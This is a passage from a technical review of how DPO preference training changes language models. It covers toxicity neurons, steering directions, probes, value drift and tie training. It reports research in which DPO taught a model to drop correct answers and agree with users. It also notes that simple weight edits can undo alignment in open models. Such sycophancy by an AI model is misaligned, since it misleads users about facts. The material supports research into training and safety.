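The reversal shows that the toxic neurons still worked. It is weaker evidence that DPO reduced toxicity by quietening them, since amplifying the same neurons tenfold would probably make almost any version of the model more toxic. The training pairs also favour this explanation because of how they were made. Lee and colleagues produced the toxic continuations by pushing GPT-2's activations towards the same probe, so the chosen and rejected texts differed along that direction by construction.

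The paper's examples include changes of both style and behaviour, and both kinds lower a toxicity score. Given the prompt "You are such a piece of", GPT-2 originally swore and then repeated the insult. After DPO it continued with "work. I have been a fan of your work", which turns the insult into praise. Given "Holy", it switched from a swear word to "cow" and went on praising a book as before, so only the tone changed.

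### Most of the effect lies elsewhere

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, used patching to test whether DPO works by quietening toxic neurons. They ran DPO with Lee's pairs on GPT-2 Medium and three larger pretrained models. Then, in each original model, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to the average activations those neurons had after DPO. If the explanation is right, this should reduce toxicity almost as much as DPO did.

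The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 1. (Yang and colleagues used a different toxicity classifier, so their GPT-2 scores differ from Lee's.)

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Activations edited, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.203 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.216 |
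| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.125 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Lee's explanation therefore covers part of the effect in GPT-2, the model it was based on, but very little of it in Llama and Gemma.

The rest came from small shifts spread over all the neurons. The average change in activation ranged from 0.66% in Llama to 16.7% in Mistral. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from the toxic direction and the others moved towards it. The reduction in toxicity was the difference between these two large, opposing effects.

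When Yang and colleagues patched all the neurons that had moved away from toxicity, toxicity fell to within 0.04 of DPO's score in Llama and Gemma, and below it in GPT-2 and Mistral. This result is less impressive because they had selected the neurons for moving in that direction. But they gave each neuron its own fixed value, the same for every prompt, so much of DPO's effect on these prompts doesn't seem to depend on what the prompt is about.

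The last column shows the effect of editing activations directly, without DPO or preference pairs. The edit shifted each activation by 1%, so as to reduce toxicity, in the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the probe, whether positively or negatively. This matched DPO on Llama and beat it on the other three models. Compared with DPO, the edit had mixed results for Llama's language quality. The edited model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real text (0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO and 0.225 originally), but it predicted ordinary text better than the DPO model did.

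So a crude adjustment can match DPO on this task, but DPO may make a different one, because different changes to a network can have the same result. Yang and colleagues also suggest that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities, so a small disturbance anywhere might bring them back. This is a reasonable inference from such small shifts, but they measured toxicity rather than resistance to attack.

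### The claim that DPO adds one vector

In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case that DPO changes models only shallowly. They argue that models learn "to behave, not to believe" because DPO adds nearly the same vector to the model's final hidden state whatever the prompt.

Their argument starts from the last layer's token vectors, $W_z$. A token's score is its vector multiplied by the final hidden state $h$, so for a preferred token $c$ and a rejected token $r$, the difference in log-probability is

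$$\log \pi(c \mid x) - \log \pi(r \mid x) = h \cdot (W_c - W_r)$$

If the token vectors are frozen, training can widen this gap only by moving $h$ along $W_c - W_r$, the difference that Razin's team used to explain likelihood displacement.

Raina and colleagues then used DPO to train the pretrained Llama 2 7B on two sets of assistant conversations. For each new prompt, they subtracted the original model's final hidden state from the DPO model's, and they averaged these differences to get a steering direction. Most of the individual differences had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the steering direction, so they were nearly parallel to it. When they broke the differences down into independent directions, the second largest was less than a tenth the size of the largest, so the change was close to "rank one", or a single direction.

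Finally, they subtracted the steering direction from the DPO model's hidden states, and its behaviour returned almost to that of the original. Moving the original model's states along a preference direction improved its alignment scores up to a point, after which the answers began to drift from what the user had asked. (The paper also credits earlier work with finding such reversals, but its reference list is unreliable, so only its own experiments count as evidence.)

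The equation explains less than the paper suggests, because it doesn't describe anything specific to DPO. It is true of any language model with an ordinary output layer, before or after any kind of training. SFT also moves the hidden state towards the vector of the right token and away from the others.

It also applies to a single next token. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that for two whole answers it holds exactly only at the position where they first differ, and that the direction depends on which two tokens are being compared. Contrasting "Yes" with "No" gives one direction and contrasting "Paris" with "Lyon" gives another, and the algebra does not require the two to be parallel.

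The argument for a single direction therefore rests on the three measurements, which are mostly the same finding in different forms. If the shifts are nearly parallel and similar in length, one direction has to dominate when they are broken into components, and subtracting the average shift has to bring each hidden state back close to where it started.

And "nearly parallel" leaves room for a lot. Suppose each shift is the sum of a part shared by all prompts, with length 1, and a part specific to the prompt, at right angles to it, with length $s$. The cosine with the shared direction is then

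$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

A cosine of 0.94 gives $s = 0.36$, so the part specific to the prompt is still more than a third as long as the shared part. Even when the average cosine is high, that smaller part might be what separates a request the model should refuse from one it should answer.

The shared part of the shift may come from the model learning to reply like an assistant instead of continuing the text, which could shift every prompt in the same way, because Raina and colleagues started from a pretrained model with no SFT. SFT on the chosen answers might produce equally parallel shifts, but they don't report that comparison. They also don't compare the steering direction with a random vector of the same length. That check is useful because steering often works less well than hoped. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), one learned intervention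 raised its reward during training but did no better than a random direction on new tasks.

Yang's experiments offer some independent support for the idea that DPO acts along a single direction. Subtracting the same vector, a toxicity probe, from the last layer for every prompt achieved between 50% (Mistral) and 94% (Gemma) of DPO's reduction in toxicity. That is a large share for one vector, but toxicity is a narrow trait and all the prompts were chosen to provoke it.

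No measurement supports the claim about belief. Researchers could test it by checking whether a model keeps the same position when a question is rephrased, or relies on that position when reasoning about something else. Raina and colleagues list consistency across paraphrases among the directions for future work. In their slogan, they also concede that DPO changes behaviour, which contradicts the style view. A change in behaviour is still real if it can be reversed. After DPO, GPT-2 wrote less than half as much toxic text, by Lee's measure, until researchers edited its weights to amplify seven neurons.

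### Six methods on three model families

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, ran an experiment that tests whether DPO only adds a constant vector to the hidden states, although they don't present it that way. They trained three finished chat models with six methods (PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, GRPO and KTO) on versions of UltraFeedback. For each resulting model, they subtracted the hidden state for the rejected answer from the one for the chosen answer, and trained a probe to tell from the difference which answer was chosen. If DPO only added a constant vector, the vector would cancel out in the subtraction and the probe's accuracy would not change.

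The table shows the accuracy of the best probe for each model and the model's score on MT-Bench, a chat test in which GPT-5.4-mini gave each of the model's 80 replies a mark out of ten.

| Model | Probe, before → DPO | Probe, before → KTO | MT-Bench, before → DPO | MT-Bench, before → KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 76.6% → 76.7% | 76.6% → 92.2% | 4.84 → 4.70 | 4.84 → 4.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.4% → 80.3% | 84.4% → 95.8% | 6.33 → 6.45 | 6.33 → 6.31 |
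| Qwen3 4B | 89.0% → 84.7% | 89.0% → 97.0% | 7.35 → 7.39 | 7.35 → 7.28 |

DPO lowered probe accuracy by about four points on Llama and Qwen, so it must have done something other than add a constant. It hardly affected accuracy on SmolLM3. SimPO, with the same data and learning rate as DPO, left probe accuracy almost unchanged on all three models. These probes worked best in the middle or later-middle layers, whereas D-STEER's measurements concern the top of the network. Both results could therefore be right, but if so, measuring only the top layers misses some of what DPO changes.

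Sinha and colleagues also compared features, which are directions in the activations that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as flattery or computer code. They trained a network called a crosscoder to find features in the original and the trained model together. After DPO, many features were present in both models but pointed in different directions, and Sinha and colleagues think this rotation weakened the probes. This evidence is limited because about 95% of the crosscoder's features had stopped activating by the end of its training. The researchers describe the whole analysis as diagnostic because they didn't intervene on any component to see whether the output changed.

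They also make the stronger claim that DPO degrades a model's "understanding of preferences". The MT-Bench scores give little support for this. Models trained with KTO had by far the best probes but scored slightly below the starting model in all three families, while those trained with DPO scored slightly above it in the two families where their probes got worse. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* notes that a probe can learn anything that tends to accompany the label. In preference data, that includes answer length and layout, so a weaker probe might mean only that the model represents length less plainly.

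The scores also provide little evidence that DPO made these models write much better. Role-play scores fell after DPO in all three model families, although about ten replies per category is too few to conclude much from this. The training was light and updated only a small set of added weights in models that had already been through post-training. The only large change came with ORPO, which lowered Llama's score from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41. ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's, so these drops may be due more to the settings than to the method.

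### Layers that work against each other

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, intervened on components and compared a DPO model with its own SFT checkpoint. Their main task gives the model a passage that contradicts what it learned in pretraining, and the preferred answer is the one the passage supports. DPO changed Llama 3 8B's behaviour on this task, raising the share of responses that contained the preferred answer from 59.4% to 88.9%.

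To find out where the change came from, the researchers switched off the model's 32 attention layers, which carry information between words, one at a time and measured how much the preference for the right answer changed. In the SFT model, on 283 of 300 questions, at least one layer clearly supported the right answer and at least one clearly opposed it.

DPO changed the average effect of a layer by 1.00 on their scale, twice their threshold for a clear push. Eight of the 32 attention layers reversed their influence on the answer, but 11 still worked against the right answer on average. This fits Yang's account of large opposing effects with a modest net result. The reversals don't fit the idea that DPO makes only a superficial change to the network.

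Zhang and colleagues also froze the SFT model and trained small controllers to adjust a few of its hidden states, using a loss like DPO's. Each controller had between 256 and 16,384 parameters, while the model had billions. On Reddit summaries, one controller raised the win rate against human-written references from 44.4% to 61.7% for GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model. This was close to DPO's 62.1%.

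On the conflicting passages, when the controller acted only while Llama 3 was reading the prompt, 82.5% of the responses contained the right answer and 64.7% consisted of that answer alone, compared with 44.0% after DPO. When it also acted while the model was writing, 81.9% still contained the right answer, but none gave it alone. Controllers trained on the same preference can therefore lead the model to the right answer about equally often but change the form of its responses in different ways.

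Like Vergara-Browne's short programs, these small controllers greatly changed a model's answers. DPO itself may still have made a larger and messier change than necessary.

### Four meanings of "shallow"

In these papers, the word covers at least four properties. A change can be small, localised, reversible or stylistic, and it can have any of these properties without the others.

The best-supported claim about these changes is that they are small, at least in the weights. Lee's and Yang's teams both found that the weight vectors hardly changed direction. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven methods, including DPO, changed only 5% to 30% of a model's weights and left the rest effectively unchanged. But the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effects, since Llama's toxicity halved even when its activations shifted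 by less than 1%.

Most of the evidence is against a localised change. In Yang's models, the effect ran through hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, few weights changed, but they were scattered over nearly all of the model's weight matrices. The update to almost every matrix was close to full rank, meaning that it acted in nearly every available direction. This doesn't contradict D-STEER's rank-one result, which is about hidden states, because a complicated change in the weights can still move the final hidden state in roughly the same direction for most prompts.

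DPO's changes are reversible, but that means little by itself, because anyone who has kept the original weights can completely undo any training. The effort required is what matters. Rescaling seven neurons or subtracting one vector takes very little, which is a real security problem for open models because anyone can download and edit their weights. An ordinary user of a hosted chatbot can't make these edits.

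Of the four properties, only the stylistic one bears directly on whether DPO mainly changes how models write. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest internal evidence. The researchers froze two Gemma 2 chat models and trained an adapter on UltraFeedback, using SimPO's loss instead of DPO's. The adapter could only strengthen or weaken labelled features. An automatic classifier had sorted some of these into style features (such as Markdown, lists and punctuation) and alignment features (such as ethics, safety and honesty).

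The adapter raised the share of active features that were style features by 155% in the 2-billion-parameter model and 256% in the 9-billion one. It lowered the share of alignment features by 44% and 54%. Ferrao and colleagues then blocked the adapter from changing one group of features at a time. In the smaller model, blocking changes to the style features raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while blocking changes to the alignment features raised it only to 2.63. In the larger model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 with the style features blocked and to 2.67 with the alignment features blocked.

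This is good evidence that changing style is an easy way to satisfy a preference loss on UltraFeedback, but weaker evidence that ordinary preference training works this way. The adapter cut the larger model's score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, from 75.7% to zero, while a fully trained SimPO version of the same model scored 77.8%. Also, more than half of the features active in the original models were related to neither style nor ethics. Features that represent facts or steps of reasoning would be among them, so the comparison leaves out whether the answer was right.

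## Experiments that vary what the preference pairs contrast

Researchers can't easily separate the effects of DPO from those of the preference pairs by studying a finished model. Several teams have therefore changed the pairs, sometimes only by swapping the labels, while keeping the starting model and the method fixed. These experiments come closest to showing what causes a model to change.

In experiments that varied what the preference pairs contrasted, DPO changed layout when the pairs differed in layout, and it changed opinions or accuracy when the pairs differed in those. The main experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and many relied on synthetic pairs or multiple-choice questions, so the effects may not be the same size in large commercial assistants.

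### Preferring three headings to two

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) began with a purely stylistic difference, the number of bold section headings in an answer. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on answers with different numbers of these headings. Before training, the model wrote 5.9 per answer.

| Training | Bold headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
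| SFT on answers with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with three | 6.1 |

SFT moved the number of headings the model used towards the number in the examples. DPO taught the model to use more headings, and it went far beyond anything in the data, until it was making nearly every word a heading. Reversing the preference labels reversed the effect, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, so the difference in headings between the paired answers must have caused the change.

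The DPO loss has no term that limits an answer to three headings. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios widens, and a stronger general tendency to use headings widens that gap. Park and colleagues found a similar effect with length, where answers became twice as long after training on pairs whose lengths differed by only a few per cent.

### Weak answers that improved a stronger model

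The delta learning hypothesis holds that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, even if neither is better than what it already writes.

To test this on a realistic scale, Geng and colleagues used DPO to train the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on pairs in which Qwen 2.5 3B generated every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B generated every rejected one. This raised Tülu's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The official Tülu 3 preference data, which used much stronger models to generate answers and GPT-4o to judge them, raised it to 63.0.

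The AlpacaEval score rose from 12.2 to 36.1, which accounts for about a third of the average gain across the 11 benchmarks. The average on the other ten, which don't depend on a judge's preference, still rose from 61.7 to 66.1.

Some of that could be ordinary learning from a better model, since Qwen 2.5 3B was much stronger than Tülu on MATH, a set of competition problems. This is less likely to explain the gains from a pairing of two Llama models. Llama 3.2 3B, which wrote the chosen answers, solved 75.7% of the GSM8K problems, and the 1B model, which wrote the rejected ones, solved 44.4%. Training on their answers raised Tülu's score from 76.0% to 81.5%, higher than either Llama model's. Its MMLU score rose from 66.1% to 68.8%, although the better Llama model scored only 62.9%.

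Geng and colleagues removed the strongest models' answers from UltraFeedback and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the remaining data. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5.

They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the cosine between that direction and the correct one. Suppose the better teacher has a cosine of 0.5 and the worse one 0.2. Subtracting the worse teacher's direction from the better one's leaves a vector with a component of 0.3 along the correct direction, which can help even a student whose cosine is 0.8. The rest of the vector is error. Over a short training run, this error does little harm unless it lines up with the student's errors, which random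 errors rarely do in a space with many dimensions. The habits of real writers, such as frequent use of bullet points, aren't random, so they may line up with the student's errors more often.

Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets from all the pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the gap in rating between chosen and rejected answers until it reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Once the chosen answers were as good as those of Tülu, the model being trained, their quality mattered much less. This is hard to reconcile with *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which treats the quality of the chosen answers as the most important factor. Training on two of the pairings made Tülu worse. In these, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion one. Both answers were far better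 than Tülu's own, and DPO made Tülu less likely to produce either.

Curci and colleagues got no gain from pairs of this kind on the smaller OLMo 2 1B, which they attributed to differences in formatting. Geng's pairs probably contained such differences too, yet Tülu 3 8B improved, and OLMo 2 7B rose from 50.0 to 55.0. Formatting differences therefore don't always stop a model from learning about content. It is unclear why they do in one case and not in another. The size of the student may matter, or how differently the two writers format their answers.

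### Stances on contested questions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' stances, which count as behaviour, changed through training. They put 550 questions on 11 contested topics to each checkpoint, sampled five answers to each question, and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. They measured drift as the change in the average probability of a stance.

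SFT set the models' stances early. When Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca instead raised its probability of giving a supportive answer by 15 points. Both shifts matched the most common stance in the training data. Of the relevant examples, 72% were neutral in WildChat (many of them refusals) and 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

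DPO on UltraFeedback then changed little. Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the data was the reason, because the chosen and rejected answers in most pairs took nearly the same stance. So they had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one for and one against the value in question. They trained on these pairs once with the supportive answer as chosen and once with the labels swapped.

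The table shows the change in support and opposition after DPO, in percentage points. The figures for the synthetic pairs come from Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat.

| Topic | UltraFeedback | Synthetic, support chosen | Synthetic, opposition chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +7 / +6 | +84 / +2 | −5 / +90 |
| Immigration | +2 / +10 | +53 / −2 | −6 / +46 |
| Action on climate change | +1 / +10 | +44 / −2 | −40 / +57 |

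Swapping the labels turned a model that mostly supported abortion into one that mostly opposed it. The UltraFeedback result is evidence that DPO on that dataset mainly changes how models write about these questions, but the synthetic result shows that DPO can also change the positions they take.

Bhatia and colleagues say preference optimisation on standard data causes "minimal to no value drift", which is a little too strong. DPO on UltraFeedback lowered neutrality on these topics by 10 to 13 points, not far from the 15-point shift they treat as a real effect of SFT on Alpaca. SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points on the same dataset, so a lack of contrast between the pairs can't fully explain the limited drift.

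They also conclude that DPO strengthens stances the SFT model already leans towards and only partly installs others. That fits immigration, but not the full set of topics. By their own table, opposition rose by an average of 49 points over the 11 topics when it was the chosen stance, and support rose by 42 when it was. (Support probably started higher on several topics, which left it less room to rise.)

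PPO and SimPO moved this model much less than DPO did on the synthetic pairs, and Bhatia and colleagues attribute the difference to the algorithms. But they trained DPO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, twenty times the rate for the other two, so the difference could come from the loss, the larger steps, or both. The high rate makes the UltraFeedback result more convincing, because DPO left the stances mostly unchanged even with larger steps.

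They write that a smaller beta keeps a DPO model closer to its reference model, which is the opposite of the usual reading and of what they report for PPO. The loss supports the usual reading, because a small beta lets training push the log-ratios further apart. A large beta does multiply the gradient, which could speed up early training, but Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels this rescaling. The remark may be a slip, and the swapped-label result doesn't depend on it.

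### Mixing two groups' opinions

Real preference data rarely favours the same side in every example. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the proportion that favoured each side. They selected American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They then built 11 training sets in which the share of examples matching one group's answer ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

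They trained three pretrained models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, in five ways: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same question. The stages before the last normally used a balanced mix, to isolate the last stage's effect.

Their agreement score counts the questions on which the model gives each group's majority answer:

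$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

In a hypothetical case, 70% of the training examples carry the Democratic answer. After training, the model gives the Democratic answer to 81 questions out of 100, the Republican answer to 9, and some other answer to 10. Agreement excludes the other answers, so it is 81/90, or 0.9. The amplification score is agreement minus the Democratic share of the training examples, here 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. A model whose agreement matched the training mix would score 0.

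All five training paths amplified the majority opinion on reworded training questions. Amplification was strong when the path ended in DPO and weakest when it ended in GRPO. It was also strong after SFT alone, so it isn't specific to DPO. On questions not covered in training, the models still shifted towards the majority, but less, and the shift levelled off once the training mix went beyond about 70 to 30. Letting the models reason before answering kept agreement close to the training mix.

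In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues started from 11 Llama models with Democratic agreement scores between 0.00 and 0.99 and tried to bring them back to the middle. More SFT on a roughly balanced mix of opinions worked for all of them, but DPO on a balanced mix left each model close to where it had started. DPO neutralised a strong leaning only when a clear majority of the opinions in its data opposed that leaning.

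Both results for DPO follow from its loss. Suppose answer $a$ is the chosen one in a share $q$ of the pairs that set it against answer $b$. The loss is lowest when the modelled preference equals $q$, which means

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With a 70% majority and beta at 0.1, the last factor is $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800. A model that started undecided would then give the majority answer almost every time. With a balanced mix, the factor is 1 and the model keeps its original leaning. If it started at odds of 99 to 1 for the Democratic answer, about 61% of the pairs would have to favour the Republican answer to make the odds even. Real training stops before it reaches this optimum, so these numbers are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

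DPO with an even-handed preference set is therefore unlikely to do much to correct a biased SFT model. However, the experiment is narrow, since the models picked numbered options and agreement with a group's majority survey answer is a limited measure of a model's values.

### Traits that no single pair shows

A model can pick up unwanted behaviour from preference pairs even if nobody puts opinions into them. The clearest case is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of the truth.

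*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measures sycophantic agreement with factual multiple-choice questions that the model initially answers correctly. The user then objects in one of 11 ways, and the score is the percentage of cases in which the model switches to a wrong answer. Olmo 3 7B scored 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO.

About half of Olmo 3's preference pairs follow the delta learning recipe, in which Qwen3 32B writes the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. The larger Qwen gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training the SFT model on these pairs alone raised sycophancy to 35%, while the same training with only the labels swapped resulted in 0.6%. SFT on the chosen answers from the full preference set increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, while six other preference methods raised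 it at least as much as DPO did.

The pairs contain almost nothing that looks like sycophancy. Only 4% are conversations with more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 examples, usually something the model had missed. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspicious examples barely helped, which suggests the signal is spread thinly over the whole set.

DPO doesn't increase sycophancy with every dataset. Training on the official Tülu 3 data, whose answers came from a mixed pool of models, slightly lowered it. When the researchers kept the Tülu prompts but regenerated the answers with the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

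What the model learns from the pairs is less certain. Over 15 further DPO runs, the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. But larger models also tend to be more sycophantic, so the student may have moved towards large-model behaviour in general. One of the 11 objections also includes the instruction "Acknowledge the mistake", so giving in to it is partly instruction-following, a skill that DPO is supposed to improve. Whatever the cause, the model abandons correct answers more often, which changes in length or layout can't explain.

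In a much smaller experiment, researchers tested whether it matters who labels the pairs. They trained four copies of Qwen2.5 0.5B with DPO, each on about 600 choices by raters from one country: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. All the conversations were on neutral topics. The American and British models differed reliably on three of 22 features of style, such as their use of colons and question marks, but all three differences were small. Chance alone would produce about one such difference in 22 comparisons. A classifier could tell the two models' answers apart only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

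On survey questions, no model agreed reliably more with the people of its own country than with others. The Chilean and Mexican models did slightly worse on their own countries' opinions. This is weak evidence against transfer, because the model was small and there were few pairs. The contrast within pairs was also much weaker than in the sycophancy experiment, where one model wrote every chosen answer and another wrote every rejected one. Liu and colleagues did find that opinions can transfer through neutral data with SFT. They trained smaller models on their opinionated models' answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and the smaller models took on some of the leaning.

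### Human teachers as the chosen writers

In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) used preference pairs that favour an expert's work over a model's. Such pairs should be ideal if quality were all that mattered. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both already trained as chat models, to write mathematics problems for school students and to comment on student essays. The human examples came from a well-regarded curriculum and from 61 experienced teachers. For DPO, the human text was always the chosen answer and a model's attempt at the same task was the rejected one.

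The teachers asked students to interpret or connect ideas more often than the models did. Mechanical fixes, such as correcting a spelling, appeared in 48% of the teachers' comments and 73% of the models'. Yet DPO left the models' mix of comment types largely unchanged. The training loss collapsed almost immediately, and Tan and colleagues attribute this to how easily a model can distinguish human comments from machine-written ones by style.

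The figures make that explanation plausible. A classifier that looked only for mechanical fixes, and guessed when both comments or neither had one, would pick out the teacher's comment about 63% of the time. If style nearly always identifies the teacher's comment, the pairs soon lose their weight in training and teach the model little about what teachers ask for. Rewriting both comments in a common style would settle whether this happened, but Tan and colleagues didn't do that.

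In mathematics, DPO made the wording of Llama's problems much more varied, and closer to the human level on a measure of repeated phrases, but the tasks hardly changed. About 96% of the acceptable problems involved calculating or constructing something, such as a graph, both before training and after it (the figure after training pools SFT and DPO). Only 76% of Llama's problems after DPO were solvable. SFT on the teachers' comments changed what the models asked, but not for the better. The models overproduced praise and stock questions, so 41.5% of their comments contained a question, compared with 27% in the training data.

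### Ties as a remedy

One way to weaken a shortcut is to add pairs in which it doesn't help. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, call these ties. The two answers are equally good but differ in some feature that shouldn't matter, and a coin toss decides which one to label as chosen. Averaged over both outcomes, the DPO loss for a tie with margin $m$ is

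$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The loss on a tie is 0.69 when the model is indifferent between the answers and 1.13 when it favours one of them by a margin of 2. A preference in either direction raises the loss, so ties push the model towards indifference about the feature that differs between the answers. Ties provide no training signal about quality, because the answers are equally good.

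In a simplified model with evenly spread features, Moya and colleagues prove that ties multiply the weight on spurious features by at most

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs in the training set, $\lambda$ is how much the spurious features vary in ordinary pairs, and $\sigma^2$ is how much they vary in ties. If half the pairs are ties and the features vary five times as much in them, the weight falls to a sixth of its former value or less.

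*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, the team's own summary, describes a test of the idea on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct with an invented task. The model had to choose between two hotels for a user. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but in the training data, irrelevant facts such as lobby size and number of employees also correlated with quality. The table shows how often the model chose the better hotel.

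| Training | Irrelevant facts still track quality | No longer track it | Point the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| DPO with ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Ordinary DPO looks just as good as training with ties until the correlation changes, so developers won't find the problem by testing on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data. The model trained with ties did better when the irrelevant facts were misleading than when they carried no information. This is odd, because any remaining reliance on them should have made it do worse. Either the two tests differ in difficulty or training with ties overcorrected for that reliance.

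Moya and colleagues give sycophancy as a main motivation, but their language-model experiment covers only hotels. Sycophancy would be a harder case because the signal in Olmo 3's data is spread over pairs that look harmless, whereas in the hotel task they knew which facts were irrelevant and could build ties around them. They describe building ties at scale as an open problem.

Changing the training method may not remove the problem either. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT, DPO and KTO on synthetic tasks with weak and strong spurious correlations, and the results varied from task to task.

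Later work tries to get the same benefit from fewer ties. A model learns nothing from a tie if it already favours neither answer, so in *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues first train with ordinary DPO, then measure the model's margin on each candidate tie and keep those with the largest margins in either direction. This selection needs only the probabilities of the answers, not gradients. Training on the selected ties reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as training on a larger number of ties picked at random.

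*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels its extra pairs deliberately instead of at random, so that their stylistic bias cancels the bias in the ordinary pairs. This removes an average difference in style that random labels would leave in the data, but the correction has to be the right size. It also doesn't remove bias caused by the correlation between style and factual accuracy.
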